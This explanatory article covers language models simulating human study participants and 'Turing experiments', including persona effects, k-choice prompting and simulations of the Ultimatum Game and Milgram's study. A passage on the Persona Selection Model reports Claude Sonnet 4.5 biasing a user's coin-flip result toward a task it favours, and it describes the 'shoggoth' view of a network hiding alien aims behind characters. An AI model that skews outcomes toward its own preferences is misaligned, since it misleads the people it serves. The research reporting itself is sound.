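# Language models as simulated people, and the Turing experiments that test them

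## What does it mean for a language model to simulate a person?

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since people wrote most of the text from which the models learn, researchers can ask a model to answer as a particular sort of person would, such as a retired teacher in Ohio or a student called Ms. Olson. They give it a survey question or the script of a psychology experiment and compare its answers with those of real people. Each respondent the model generates is called a simulated participant. The description that sets it up is called a persona, and may be a surname or the transcript of a long interview.

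Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, turned this comparison into a test called the Turing experiment, in which a model has to simulate a whole sample of participants in a human study rather than one convincing individual. Survey researchers build "silicon samples" to match the make-up of a population, and other groups build "digital twins" from data about one real person. Simulation is attractive because human participants cost money, representative samples are hard to recruit, and many people never return questionnaires. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, hope that accurate simulations could ease all these problems, but found that few social scientists had adopted the method.

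### From probabilities to answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens so far (the context), a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Formally, it is a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a program produces text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the context, and repeating.

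Suppose a prompt reads: "The reporter asked a resident whether the town should close Main Street to cars at weekends. The resident answered:" The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.44 and "no" 0.36, with the other 0.20 spread over words like "well" and "maybe". A researcher who wants only yes or no can drop the other words and rescale, so that yes gets 0.44/0.80 = 0.55 and no gets 0.45. Aher and colleagues use this method. They call the total probability of the valid answers, here 0.80, the validity rate, and use it to check whether the prompt produces usable answers. If the program draws randomly from the rescaled probabilities, about 55 runs in 100 come out as yes. If it always picks the more likely word instead, all 100 runs come out as yes.

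Now add a persona: "Carla owns a hardware shop and drives to work." The probabilities shift, and Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give a formula that helps to explain why:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $u$ is the next utterance, $c$ is the context, and $z$ is everything unstated about the speaker, such as mood, beliefs and goals. The formula averages the answers that all possible speakers would give, with more weight on speakers who fit the context better. Suppose the town has only drivers and walkers, and 20 percent of drivers and 90 percent of walkers favour closing the street. Without a persona, the model weights the two groups equally, and the probability of yes is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55. Adding Carla's description doesn't change the network, but it moves the weights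 to 0.9 for drivers and 0.1 for walkers, so the probability of yes falls to 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.27.

The 0.27 is closer to the share of people fitting Carla's description who would say yes than to a measure of how torn she feels, because the description fits many people. It also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so Carla's 27 percent becomes 12 percent. The researcher's choice of temperature therefore partly determines how much the answers in a simulated sample vary.

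### Base models and assistants

The description so far applies to a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Commercial chatbots also go through a further stage called post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how this works at the AI company Anthropic. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant, then adjust the network to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Given the Main Street question, an assistant answers it, while a base model may instead continue with the rest of a newspaper article.

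Post-training also has a drawback for simulation, because developers want a model to have one consistent voice, while a population has many. Kang and colleagues compared seven open-weight base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, to their post-trained versions. Each model wrote a human speaker's next turn in real conversations, eight times per conversation. On a measure of overlap between two collections of text, where 1 means that they are statistically indistinguishable, the base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three sets of online conversations, and the post-trained versions scored substantially lower.

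In a travel-planning dialogue from the same work, for example, the simulated traveller had a private list of ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the travel assistant opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the real human and the base model both replied that they were doing fine. The post-trained model said it was good and, in the same reply, asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Post-trained simulators averaged 2.8 to 6.6 such preferences per turn, depending on the model, compared with 0.9 for people. Part of that gap comes from how the preferences were counted, since these models repeated them nearly word for word, which made them easier to spot.

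There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. The models are small by the standards of late 2026, the post-trained ones were told only to continue as the user, and the task was conversation, not surveys or experiments. In one analysis, of how speakers order their requests and replies, the Qwen2.5 base model had no clear advantage over its post-trained version. With base models, replies also drift off topic and away from what the speaker wanted. Still, the direction of the finding fits Aher and colleagues' earlier concern that a model could not reproduce the differences psychologists have measured between men and women if its developers had removed every such difference.

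### Authors, improvisers and the Assistant

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a word predictor should respond to a persona because predicting text well requires some estimate of who wrote it. To demonstrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three groups of authors. The first group believes one set of propositions, the second believes another, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 of the encyclopedia's articles without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent were consistent with the first group's beliefs, 33 percent with the second's, and 36 percent only with the third's. Midway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's group from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network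 from the average state for one of the first two groups, it generated that group's propositions 89 percent of the time.

Real models do this too, but less cleanly. Andreas gave text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from 2022, a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When it said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first. Andreas also describes a test by Lin and colleagues made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38 to 58 percent, while a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20 percent.

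If Andreas is right, a language model uses a persona as evidence about who wrote the text. The persona should change the model's answers when the training text links its details to the question, and should have little effect, or mislead, when there is little writing by or about such people. Andreas cautions that the experiments show only narrow aspects of belief and intention, and only in English.

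Shanahan and colleagues compare a language model to an actor playing a role, but find the comparison slightly wrong because an actor studies one character in advance. At any moment, the model has a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, which they call a "superposition of simulacra". Each new sentence narrows it, much as in improvised theatre. They illustrate this with the game of Twenty Questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot will name something that fits its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Unless the system recorded its choice somewhere out of sight, it had not chosen an object before it was asked to name one.

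Carla, too, may have two children in one run and none in the next. Kang and colleagues argue that a few traits fit many people and the two runs have picked different ones, so the contradiction is not a model error. A short persona should therefore produce a range of people, with contradictions between runs, while a long life story should come closer to specifying one person. Facts that emerge during a run will stay fixed only if the researcher copies them into the prompt before the next question. Shanahan and colleagues add that the conversation can override the opening description, so a model that follows its persona at the first question may have drifted from it by the fiftieth.

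Their account concerns base models, but most researchers prompt assistants. Marks and colleagues extend it to assistants, arguing that a model learns a large repertoire of characters during its first training, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in the internal activity of post-trained models that tracks how assistant-like a character is, and found the same direction in the base models. If they are right, a researcher who writes a persona prompt is asking a model with a strong default character to play somebody else, and should expect traces of the default to remain.

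Post-training seems to affect what a model writes in other people's voices as well as in the Assistant's. One of their experiments gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in the user's voice. In the message, a coin flip was to decide between a task that Claude tends to choose and one that it tends to avoid, and the text broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled in the outcome that led to the favoured task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent of the time, although the Assistant's preferences should have no bearing on a user's coin flip. The tendency persisted across 50 variants of the message, while the underlying base model typically stayed near even odds.

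Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether characters fully explain a model's output. On what they call the operating system view, the network is like the laws of physics in a simulated world and has no aims of its own. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster in a friendly mask, the network has alien aims and uses characters to pursue them. A middle view allows for a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for example to keep users engaged. If either the shoggoth view or the middle view is right, knowing the persona will not always be enough to explain an answer. Marks and colleagues think the evidence counts against strong versions of the shoggoth view. They expect that much heavier post-training could weaken their own account, though they did not notice this happening in 2025.

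*Fictionalism about Personas*, a philosophical paper, objects to the word "simulation". As an alternative to realism and simulationism, it proposes that a persona is a fictional character that the model generates. Realists say that the model has the persona's mental states, but the paper argues that training does not explain how such states would arise. Simulationists say that the model simulates the persona, which raises hard conceptual questions if taken literally.

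A researcher can run a Turing experiment without settling any of this. For that purpose, a model simulates people to the extent that its answers have the same distribution as theirs. Aher and colleagues chose controlled experiments partly to avoid arguments about understanding. The mechanism matters again when someone wants to trust a simulation in a new setting. Anthis and colleagues use the term "alienness" for results that look human but come from different mechanisms. In personality questionnaires, for instance, models reproduce the broad human patterns, but the correlations between traits are much stronger than in people.

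### Testing the model or studying people

The literature often conflates two reasons for comparing simulated people with real ones. One is to find out what a model captures about human behaviour and what it distorts. Aher and colleagues present the Turing experiment this way, and they count a mismatch as a finding. For example, the designer of a science tutor needs to know whether the underlying model treats every pupil as knowing the melting point of aluminium.

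The other reason is to learn about people by using the model in their place. Anthis and colleagues mean this when they define simulations as data that researchers can use "as if it were behavioral data collected from human research subjects". For this purpose, a mismatch between the model and real people is an error, and a change that makes the model a better assistant can cause one. They give the example of a model that makes half of all chief executives women because its developers worked to reduce stereotypes. This would be inaccurate in a study of business leadership, because 90 percent of Fortune 500 chief executives were men in 2024, according to the figure they cite.

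The two aims also need different evidence. To test a model, a researcher needs a human result to compare it with. A researcher who wants to learn about people will find the model most useful where no human result exists, but nobody can check its output there. Accuracy on known studies helps only if it carries over to studies without human results, and it may not, particularly if the training data described the known studies. As Kang and colleagues point out, training data contains a great deal of what people say about their actions but no direct record of the actions, and stated intentions are a poor guide to what people go on to do. Anthis and colleagues concluded in 2025 that simulations were good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, where a false lead does little harm.

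### Four targets

Whichever aim a researcher has, "matching people" can mean four different things, and a simulation can succeed at one while failing at the others.

A population average is a single figure for a whole group, such as the 55 percent support among residents for closing Main Street. It doesn't show which residents support the closure or how strongly they feel.

The spread of answers is how members of the group differ from one another. Suppose residents rate the closure from 1 to 7, and half of them answer 1 and half answer 7. A model that answers 4 every time matches the average exactly but gives an answer that no resident gave. Anthis and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which Gao and colleagues found something similar. Each of two players names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the number is exactly one less than the opponent's. The language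 models almost always answered 19 or 20, while people's choices varied far more, with a median of 17.

A treatment effect is the difference that an experimental condition makes to the average response. Suppose support for the closure is 55 percent, but 45 percent among residents who first read an article saying that shops in the next town lost trade after a similar closure. The effect is minus 10 points. A simulation in which support falls from 75 to 65 percent misses both averages by 20 points but gets the effect exactly right. Another simulation might reproduce the 55 percent but show no change in support after the article.

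The most demanding target is one person's answers, such as whether the real shopkeeper, Carla, would say yes. A simulation of 100 residents could produce the correct 55 yeses but assign them to residents at random, in which case it would agree with the actual residents only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). People asked the same question two weeks apart do not always give the same answer, so it would be unfair to expect a simulation to match every answer. If Carla repeats only 80 percent of her own answers, a simulation that matches 80 percent of them has done as well as she would.

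## What is a Turing experiment, and how is one run?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, to find out whether a machine could match human intellect. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, then says which one is the person. If judges can't reliably tell, the machine passes.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) played the game with several language models and found that three passed. Each judge had a split screen and five minutes to chat with both witnesses at once. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, 126 undergraduates took part in one study and 158 people from Prolific, a paid survey platform, in another. The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted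 young person who knew internet culture and slang. With this persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 percent of the time. Without it, the figures fell to 36 and 38 percent. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time. In a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats, GPT-5 with a persona scored 59 percent. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also reports a pass, in Finnish, in an experiment that 36 people completed.

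Aher and colleagues wrote in 2023 that models might soon come close to winning this game, but they thought it revealed little about which people and which behaviour a model can simulate. A player can fool a judge by simulating just one plausible person, and can choose someone easy to simulate. They mention an early program that had some success by playing a 13-year-old troublemaker. The introverted young person is a similar choice. Judges tended to take typos, gaps in knowledge and informal replies as signs of a human, and all of these are plausible in such a character. The researchers had to give the model this character. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so.

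As a measure of simulation, 73 percent is also a worse score than 50. If GPT-4.5 had chatted exactly as the real witnesses did, judges couldn't have told them apart and would have picked it as the human half the time. They picked it 73 percent of the time because they noticed a real difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The results also don't show whether GPT-4.5 could play a retired teacher, how much a thousand simulated teachers would differ from one another, or how they would respond to an unfair offer of money.

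### Inputs, record and comparison

A Turing experiment replaces the judge in a Turing test with a known human study. Aher and colleagues define it as a procedure with two kinds of input. The first is participant details, such as a name, an age or an occupation. The second, which is optional, is the experimental condition, such as the sum of money on offer or the sentence to be read. The output, called a record, is a text log of one simulated session, including any decisions the participant made. The name comes from the requirement that the procedure run on a computer, which in theory is a Turing machine.

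The procedure should also be zero-shot, meaning that neither the prompts nor the model's training data include earlier results from that experiment. Otherwise the model could repeat them. Aher and colleagues admit that this is hard to enforce when other companies train the models on huge amounts of text, so they also wrote new versions of the materials for three of their four studies. The researcher then compares the program's records with the human results. Researchers can also run a simulation before the human study to help design it.

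Simulating a participant differs from asking the model for the right answer. For example, "The old man the boat" is a garden path sentence, which is grammatical but misleads readers because "man" turns out to be the verb. An ordinary test gives a language model some labelled examples and asks it to classify a new sentence. For this one, an accurate model should answer "garden path". In the Turing experiment, the prompt describes Ms. Olson judging whether the sentence is grammatical, and the model completes the report of her judgement. If the simulation is accurate, she should often wrongly call the sentence ungrammatical.

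### The k-choice prompt

Aher and colleagues query the model in two ways. The simpler one is a free completion, in which the model can write anything. They leave the temperature at 1, so the random draws follow the model's own probabilities. The other is the k-choice prompt, for questions with a fixed list of $k$ valid answers. Here the program draws nothing and rescales the probabilities of the valid answers, as in the Main Street example:

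$$p_i = \frac{p(c_i \mid s)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p(c_j \mid s)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the prompt, $c_i$ is the $i$th valid answer, and $Z$ is the validity rate. If an answer is several tokens long, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it.

One Turing experiment uses a two-choice prompt for the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would take any offer above zero, but real responders typically turn down unfair ones. The prompt begins with a statement that Ms. Huang had to accept or reject a proposal. The rules come next, followed by Mr. Wagner's proposal to take $6 and offer her $4, and the prompt breaks off after "Ms. Huang decides to".

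Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.56 and "reject" 0.38, with the other 0.06 spread over words like "think" and "ask". Then $Z$ = 0.56 + 0.38 = 0.94, and the probability that Ms. Huang accepts is 0.56/0.94, or about 60 percent. If the researcher instead ran the prompt many times and discarded invalid answers, the share of acceptances would approach the same figure. With a hundred random draws, it would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, so the k-choice prompt gives a more precise answer from a single query.

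The 60 percent applies to one pair of names and one offer. The program repeats the calculation for every pair in the pool and averages the results to get the simulated acceptance rate for $4 offers. It then does the same for each of the other whole-dollar offers from $0 to $10.

### A thousand names

Each participant in these simulations is represented by a title and a surname. Aher and colleagues took the surnames from the 2010 US census, choosing the 100 most common in each of five racial groups for which at least 90 percent of holders reported that race. Combining the 500 surnames with "Mr." or "Ms." gives 1,000 names, which could form a million pairs of proposer and responder. To keep the number manageable, they paired each surname with five others, one from each racial group, and used all four combinations of titles. This gives 500 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 pairs, in which every name plays the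 responder ten times. With 11 possible offers per pair, each model answers 110,000 prompts.

Aher and colleagues tested whether surnames have a consistent effect on the answers of text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from 2022 and the most capable of the five they used for this game. Across pairs of names, the acceptance probabilities for offers of $1 to $4 had correlations above 0.9 with one another, and so did those for $6 to $9. If names only added noise, a pair with an unusually high chance of agreeing on a $2 offer would be no more likely than any other to agree on $3. The names therefore shift the model's answers in a consistent direction. Finding out whether real people called Huang differ from real people called Wagner in the same direction would require human data broken down by group.

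A title and surname can suggest a gender and an ethnic background, but little about age, schooling, income or politics. The model fills in the rest from associations with the name in its training text. The 90 percent rule also excludes many of the most common surnames among Black Americans, such as Williams and Johnson, because they are common among white Americans too. The names that pass include Jeanbaptiste, Diallo, Mensah and Tesfaye, which suggest families from Haiti, West Africa or Ethiopia. The model is therefore often simulating a "Black participant" whose name suggests a fairly recent immigrant background.

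The five groups are also equal in size, so American Indian and Alaska Native surnames make up a fifth of the pool, far above their share of the US population. An equal split is useful for comparing groups, but a national average would require reweighting. Adding more names doesn't make the simulation more accurate. Ten thousand pairs give a very precise estimate of this model's average, but that average can still be far from the human one.

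In their experiment on general-knowledge questions, Aher and colleagues added the title "Mx." to represent non-binary participants. This took almost no work, whereas recruiting 500 non-binary people would be hard. But they had no human estimates broken down by gender, so they could not check how well the simulated estimates matched those of real non-binary people.

### Simulating Milgram's experiment step by step

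Some experiments don't fit into a single question. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, an experimenter told participants to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor, and the shocks were fake. Aher and colleagues simulated the study with a program that builds up a record of the experiment one event at a time. They ran it for 100 simulated participants, whose names combined each of two titles with the ten most common surnames from each racial group.

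The record starts with a fixed passage describing what a participant would have seen at Yale University, including a panel of 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts and a short practice round. After that, each stage goes through the same steps:

1. The program adds the current voltage and the learner's behaviour. From the 315-volt stage, for example, the learner pounds on the wall and stops answering.
2. It puts the participant's name on a new line, so that the model continues with what this person does. This is a free completion, and the program keeps only the first sentence.
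3. A two-choice prompt asks the model whether that sentence means that the participant ended the experiment. If the probability is above 0.5, the record stops there.
4. Another two-choice prompt asks whether the participant obeyed. If so, the program moves on to the next stage.
5. If not, the program adds the first of four fixed instructions from the experimenter, beginning with a request to continue, and repeats the stage. A participant who still refuses after all four has finished.

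The model therefore plays the participant and also classifies what the participant did. Without the classifier, a human would have to read every sentence in 100 records of up to 30 stages each. But the classifier's mistakes affect the result. In one published record, Mr. Lopez gives a shock at 405 volts and "runs out of the room in a panic". The program continues to 420 volts, with the experimenter sitting next to him again. Mr. Lopez then refuses four instructions in a row, and the record ends one stage later than it arguably should have.

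The first version had no termination check (step 3). In a pilot, the model repeatedly wrote that the participant had called off the experiment, but the program kept adding text as if it were still running. The model then wrote text to reconcile the contradiction, for example that the experiment had "restarted". So Aher and colleagues added the check. It also catches unplanned exits, as when one simulated participant, Ms. Wagner, pressed a red stop button that the model had made up.

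### Tuning the prompt without looking at the result

Language models are sensitive to wording, so a first attempt at a prompt rarely works. In a pilot of the general-knowledge questions, the models wrote whole sentences where the program needed a number. The final prompt asks for an integer in digits and ends with an opening bracket for the model to continue from. Aher and colleagues recommend naming the valid answers in the first few lines and removing phrases that the model keeps copying into invalid answers.

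If a researcher tries twenty wordings and keeps the one whose acceptance rates look most like people's, the match reflects the search more than the model, and might not hold for the next set of offers. Scientists call this kind of selection p-hacking when they do it with statistical tests. Aher and colleagues avoid it by improving the prompt until $Z$ is close to 1, and only then running the full simulation and looking at the outcome.

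This works because $Z$ does not depend on which valid answer the model prefers. If the probabilities for Ms. Huang were swapped, with 0.38 for "accept" and 0.56 for "reject", $Z$ would still be 0.94, but her chance of accepting would be 40 percent instead of 60. For the same reason, a high $Z$ is not evidence that a simulation is good. Text-davinci-002 had a validity rate of 99.5 percent in the Ultimatum Game, but less capable models also reached 94 to 99 percent, even though their answers hardly changed with the size of the offer.

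The rule is harder to follow for free completions, because the researcher has to read the text to check that it is coherent. In the Milgram pilot, the researchers added the termination check after they had seen participants quitting. It was a sensible repair, but the experiment measures when participants quit. Even for k-choice prompts, two wordings can have the same validity rate and different outcomes. Fixing the final wording in advance, or reporting results for several wordings, would remove the researcher's choice between them.

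### Collections of studies that a computer can run

Each of the four original experiments needed its own program. By 2026, researchers had begun to automate this work. Liu, Shang and colleagues describe a tool that turns a published paper into a program for simulated participants in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026). They noticed that most studies consist of giving people information, collecting answers and deciding what happens next. Their programs therefore have two operations that involve participants, Show and Ask, and handle everything else in ordinary Python code. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. The program uses Ask to collect the numbers, calculates the target, uses Show to report the result, and repeats this for four rounds. The simulated players remember earlier rounds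 unless the researcher switches their memory off.

Because the procedure is separate from the participants, a researcher can change the model or the personas and keep everything else fixed. Recovering the procedure from the paper is the hard part. When the tool processed an old anchoring study, in which people estimate quantities after seeing a high or low number, it couldn't read several of those numbers in the scanned PDF, so it flagged them as missing for the researcher to look up. Twelve social scientists tried the tool on studies they knew well. They had to review 98 flagged issues in total, between 4 and 15 per study, which took each of them about 20 minutes. Four research teams have since converted over a hundred papers.

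All twelve rated the tool as valuable for research, but they were judging how useful it is for understanding and piloting studies, so their ratings are not evidence that the simulated participants behave like people. Liu and colleagues say that claims about human populations still need human participants. A program like this becomes a Turing experiment only when somebody compares its output with results from human participants.

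*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. It collects 258 experiments from 100 papers on everyday reasoning, such as who is to blame for an accident or what another person believes. An AI agent converts each experiment into a standard file, and a researcher checks it against the original. Converting and checking each experiment takes about an hour. The same file generates a website for human participants and a prompt for models, so both get closely matched instructions and questions.

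They ran 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. For each experiment, they calculated $R^2$, the squared correlation between the model's average answers to the items and the human averages. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.59 on text experiments, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. To see what was achievable, they split the human participants into random halves and compared the halves, which gave 0.92 to 0.95 after a correction for the smaller samples. Noisy human data can't explain the whole gap. When 521 new people repeated 15 of the experiments, their averages matched the original ones with an $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

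Progress has been slow by the standards of AI. On text, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.51, while its much older GPT-4o scored 0.52. Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones fitted human answers better. After Wu and colleagues controlled for size, newer ones in this group had no significant advantage on text or images.

$R^2$ ignores a constant shift because it is based on correlation. If people's average ratings of three items are 20, 40 and 60, a model that answers 40, 60 and 80 gets a perfect score. CogGym also drops part of the original method. Its prompt tells the model only that it is a participant in a cognitive science experiment, with no name or other description. The simulated participants are therefore all the same character and differ only through random draws.

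### When the word probabilities are hidden

The k-choice prompt requires access to the model's probabilities. If a provider returns only finished text, the researcher has to run the same prompt repeatedly and count the answers. Wu and colleagues ran every trial ten times and used the share of runs that chose each option. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If Ms. Huang's true chance of accepting is 60 percent, about one set of ten in six will contain four acceptances or fewer, which makes her look more likely to reject. Reducing the typical error to one percentage point takes around 2,400 runs for one pair of names and one offer. The validity rate also has to be estimated by counting, as the share of replies that the program can read.

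Models that reason in writing before they answer cause a similar problem even when the probabilities are available. By the time such a model reaches "accept" or "reject", its reasoning may have almost determined the answer, so the probability at that point reflects only that one piece of reasoning. The researcher still has to run the model many times and average the results.

More runs don't help if the model nearly always gives the same reply, and Wu and colleagues found that repeated answers varied very little. To compare the spread of answers, they therefore used a prompt that begins "Do not answer as one participant" and asks the model to estimate what share of a group would give each response. They scored the estimates on a scale where 0 means a perfect match with the human distribution. On text experiments, the best models scored 0.10. Two halves of the human sample, compared with each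 other, scored 0.05, and a baseline that spreads its answers evenly over the options scored 0.28.

Estimates like these can be useful, but they are forecasts about a group and do not come from simulated participants. For example, a model might estimate that 30 percent of people would accept $2 and 60 percent would accept $4. A researcher cannot check whether the people who take $2 would also take $4, because no simulated participant faced both offers.

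## What did the first Turing experiments find?

Aher and colleagues ran four Turing experiments, all on OpenAI's GPT models. In three of them (the Ultimatum Game, garden path sentences and Milgram's obedience study), the most capable model roughly reproduced the human results. In the fourth, a set of general-knowledge questions, the more capable models answered less like people than some of the weaker ones did.

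The models are old by late-2026 standards. Aher and colleagues list the first five, from cheapest to most expensive, as text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Three newer models (text-davinci-003, the GPT-3.5 Turbo model behind ChatGPT, and GPT-4) came out too late for any experiment except the general-knowledge questions.

### Fair and unfair offers

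When people play the Ultimatum Game, responders accept almost every offer of half the money and rarely accept a tenth of it or less. Responders simulated with text-davinci-002 did the same, almost always accepting $5 or more out of $10 and rarely accepting $0 or $1.

With the four smaller models, the size of the offer made little or no difference. Text-ada-001 and text-babbage-001 tended to produce responders who accepted everything, and text-curie-001 produced responders who rejected everything. With text-davinci-001, about 60 percent of responders accepted an offer of $0. Aher and colleagues tested all eleven offers, which revealed that the two smallest models were inaccurate. People generally accept $5 offers, so a test with only that offer would have made those two models look accurate.

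Aher and colleagues took the human results for this comparison from summaries, in two book chapters, of findings that hold up across many studies. They had no records of individual players. So although the simulated curve has the right shape, nobody measured how far it was from the human curve at each offer.

### A 40-point gap between men and women

Text-davinci-002's answers also varied widely with the genders of the person making the offer and the person receiving it. Men accepted an offer of $2 out of $10 from a woman about 60 percent of the time, while women accepted the same offer from a man about 20 percent of the time. The acceptance rate for two men was similar to the rate for two women. Each mixed-gender combination covered 2,500 pairs of names, and the two sets of acceptance probabilities barely overlapped.

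The gap is a real feature of the model. Aher and colleagues report a p-value below $10^{-16}$, meaning that chance differences between names would almost never produce a gap this large. But the p-value is not evidence about how people behave.

The human results cited for comparison come from *Chivalry and Solidarity in Ultimatum Games* (Eckel and Grossman, 2001). Eckel and Grossman found that responders were more likely to accept a given offer if it came from a woman, which they called chivalry. They also found that women were more likely than men to accept a given offer, and that two women playing together almost never failed to agree.

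The simulation reproduces only the chivalry result. If same-gender pairs accept a $2 offer $s$ percent of the time, and everyone plays equally often with men and women, then simulated men accept at an average rate of $(s + 60)/2$ percent and simulated women at $(s + 20)/2$ percent. The men therefore accept 20 points more often, whereas Eckel and Grossman found that women accepted more often. Simulated pairs of women were also no more likely to agree than pairs of men.

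Other human studies make a gap of this size look even less likely. Gutekunst and Riedl (2023) describe the evidence on gender pairing in bargaining as mixed. *Strategic Interactions and Gender Cues* reports a large online experiment in six Latin American countries that told only some players their partner's gender. On average, knowing the partner's gender had no detectable effect in the Ultimatum Game. The estimates for particular pairings pointed in different directions and were mostly imprecise.

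So the 40-point gap is probably a distortion. Aher and colleagues warn that a simulation can reproduce the prejudices of the people who wrote the training text instead of the behaviour of the population, and the gap may be an example. The prompt may also have widened it. Each player is described only by a title and a surname, so "Mr." and "Ms." are among the few clues the model has, whereas a real responder can draw on their own experience.

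### Sentences that mislead the reader

One garden path sentence from the second experiment, slightly shortened, is "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed." Most readers assume that Anna dressed the baby, then reach "spit up" and have to work out that she was dressing herself. A comma after "dressed" prevents the misreading.

Aher and colleagues took 24 garden path sentences like this from a 2001 study by Christianson and colleagues, and paired each with a control version that included the comma. The 1,000 simulated participants each judged whether every sentence was grammatical. If the simulation was accurate, the participants should have called the versions without the comma ungrammatical more often.

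They did so for all 24 pairs with text-davinci-002, and by a wider margin than with any other model. Text-curie-001 also got the direction right for all 24 and text-davinci-001 for 21, but both gave the two versions similar ratings. The two smallest models tended to call every sentence ungrammatical.

The published sentences could have been in the training data, so Aher and colleagues wrote 24 more, including "While the butler answered the door that was large and green blew shut." The result was the same, and again clearest with text-davinci-002. The model can't have been repeating what it had read about these sentences.

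Half of each set used verbs like "hunted", which don't need an object. The other half used verbs like "dressed", which mean doing something to oneself when they have no object. The type that was harder for the simulated participants in the published set was easier in the new one. Human studies don't fully agree on which type is harder, so this reversal doesn't count for or against the simulation.

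Two problems limit what this success shows. First, the human figures give the share of people who still misunderstood a sentence after reading it, whereas the simulated participants judged its grammar, so only the direction of the effect can be compared, not the percentages. Second, the control sentences differ from the garden path ones by a comma that many style guides require. A model that had learned to mark down missing commas would produce the same pattern without simulating a reader's confusion. A stronger test would use controls that remove the ambiguity without a comma, such as "While Anna dressed herself the baby spit up on the bed".

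### Obeying to the last switch

In Milgram's 1963 experiment, 26 of the 40 participants, or 65 percent, continued to the last switch at 450 volts. In the simulation with text-davinci-002, 75 out of 100 did.

These figures are compatible, but 40 people are too few to make this a demanding test. The standard error of the human percentage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{40}} \approx 0.075$$

or 7.5 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side runs from 50 to 80 percent. If Milgram had tested thousands of people in the same way, the share who obeyed could plausibly have been anywhere in that range, so a simulation with 52 or 78 obedient participants would have agreed with his result just as well.

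The simulation reproduced the point at which many people began to stop, but it missed much of the variation in how long they continued after it. In both groups, that point came around the 300-volt shock, when the learner starts pounding on the wall. Of the 14 human participants who stopped, five gave 300 volts as their last shock, four gave 315, and the other five stopped at various points up to 375. Of the 25 simulated participants who stopped, 18 did so at 300 volts and only five stopped later.

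Some of those 25 endings are also doubtful. Aher and colleagues published the final sentence of each record that ended early, and in at least five the participant only consults or calls the experimenter. One "checks with the experimenter", and another looks at the experimenter, who nods. In two more, the participant is about to give the shock and the experimenter steps in to prevent it. The model, acting as classifier, counted all seven as ending the experiment. If all seven had carried on to the end, 82 of the 100 would have obeyed, which is just outside the range for people.

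Aher and colleagues thought the disobedience was arguably more surprising than the obedience. The instructions in the record clearly tell the participant to give a shock after each wrong answer, and one might expect a word predictor to continue that pattern indefinitely. But the training text almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's study, in which some participants refused.

To reduce this problem, they invented a new scenario. The participant reads aloud to a sleepy driver in a simulator, supposedly to find out which voices keep people awake. Whenever her driving is dangerous, the participant must press a button that briefly submerges the driver's chamber in water. After 20 submersions the driver pulls over and honks her horn, and after two more she falls silent. Again, 75 out of 100 simulated participants continued to the end. Twelve stopped after the twentieth submersion and seven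 after the twenty-second, so most of those who stopped did so just after the driver's behaviour changed.

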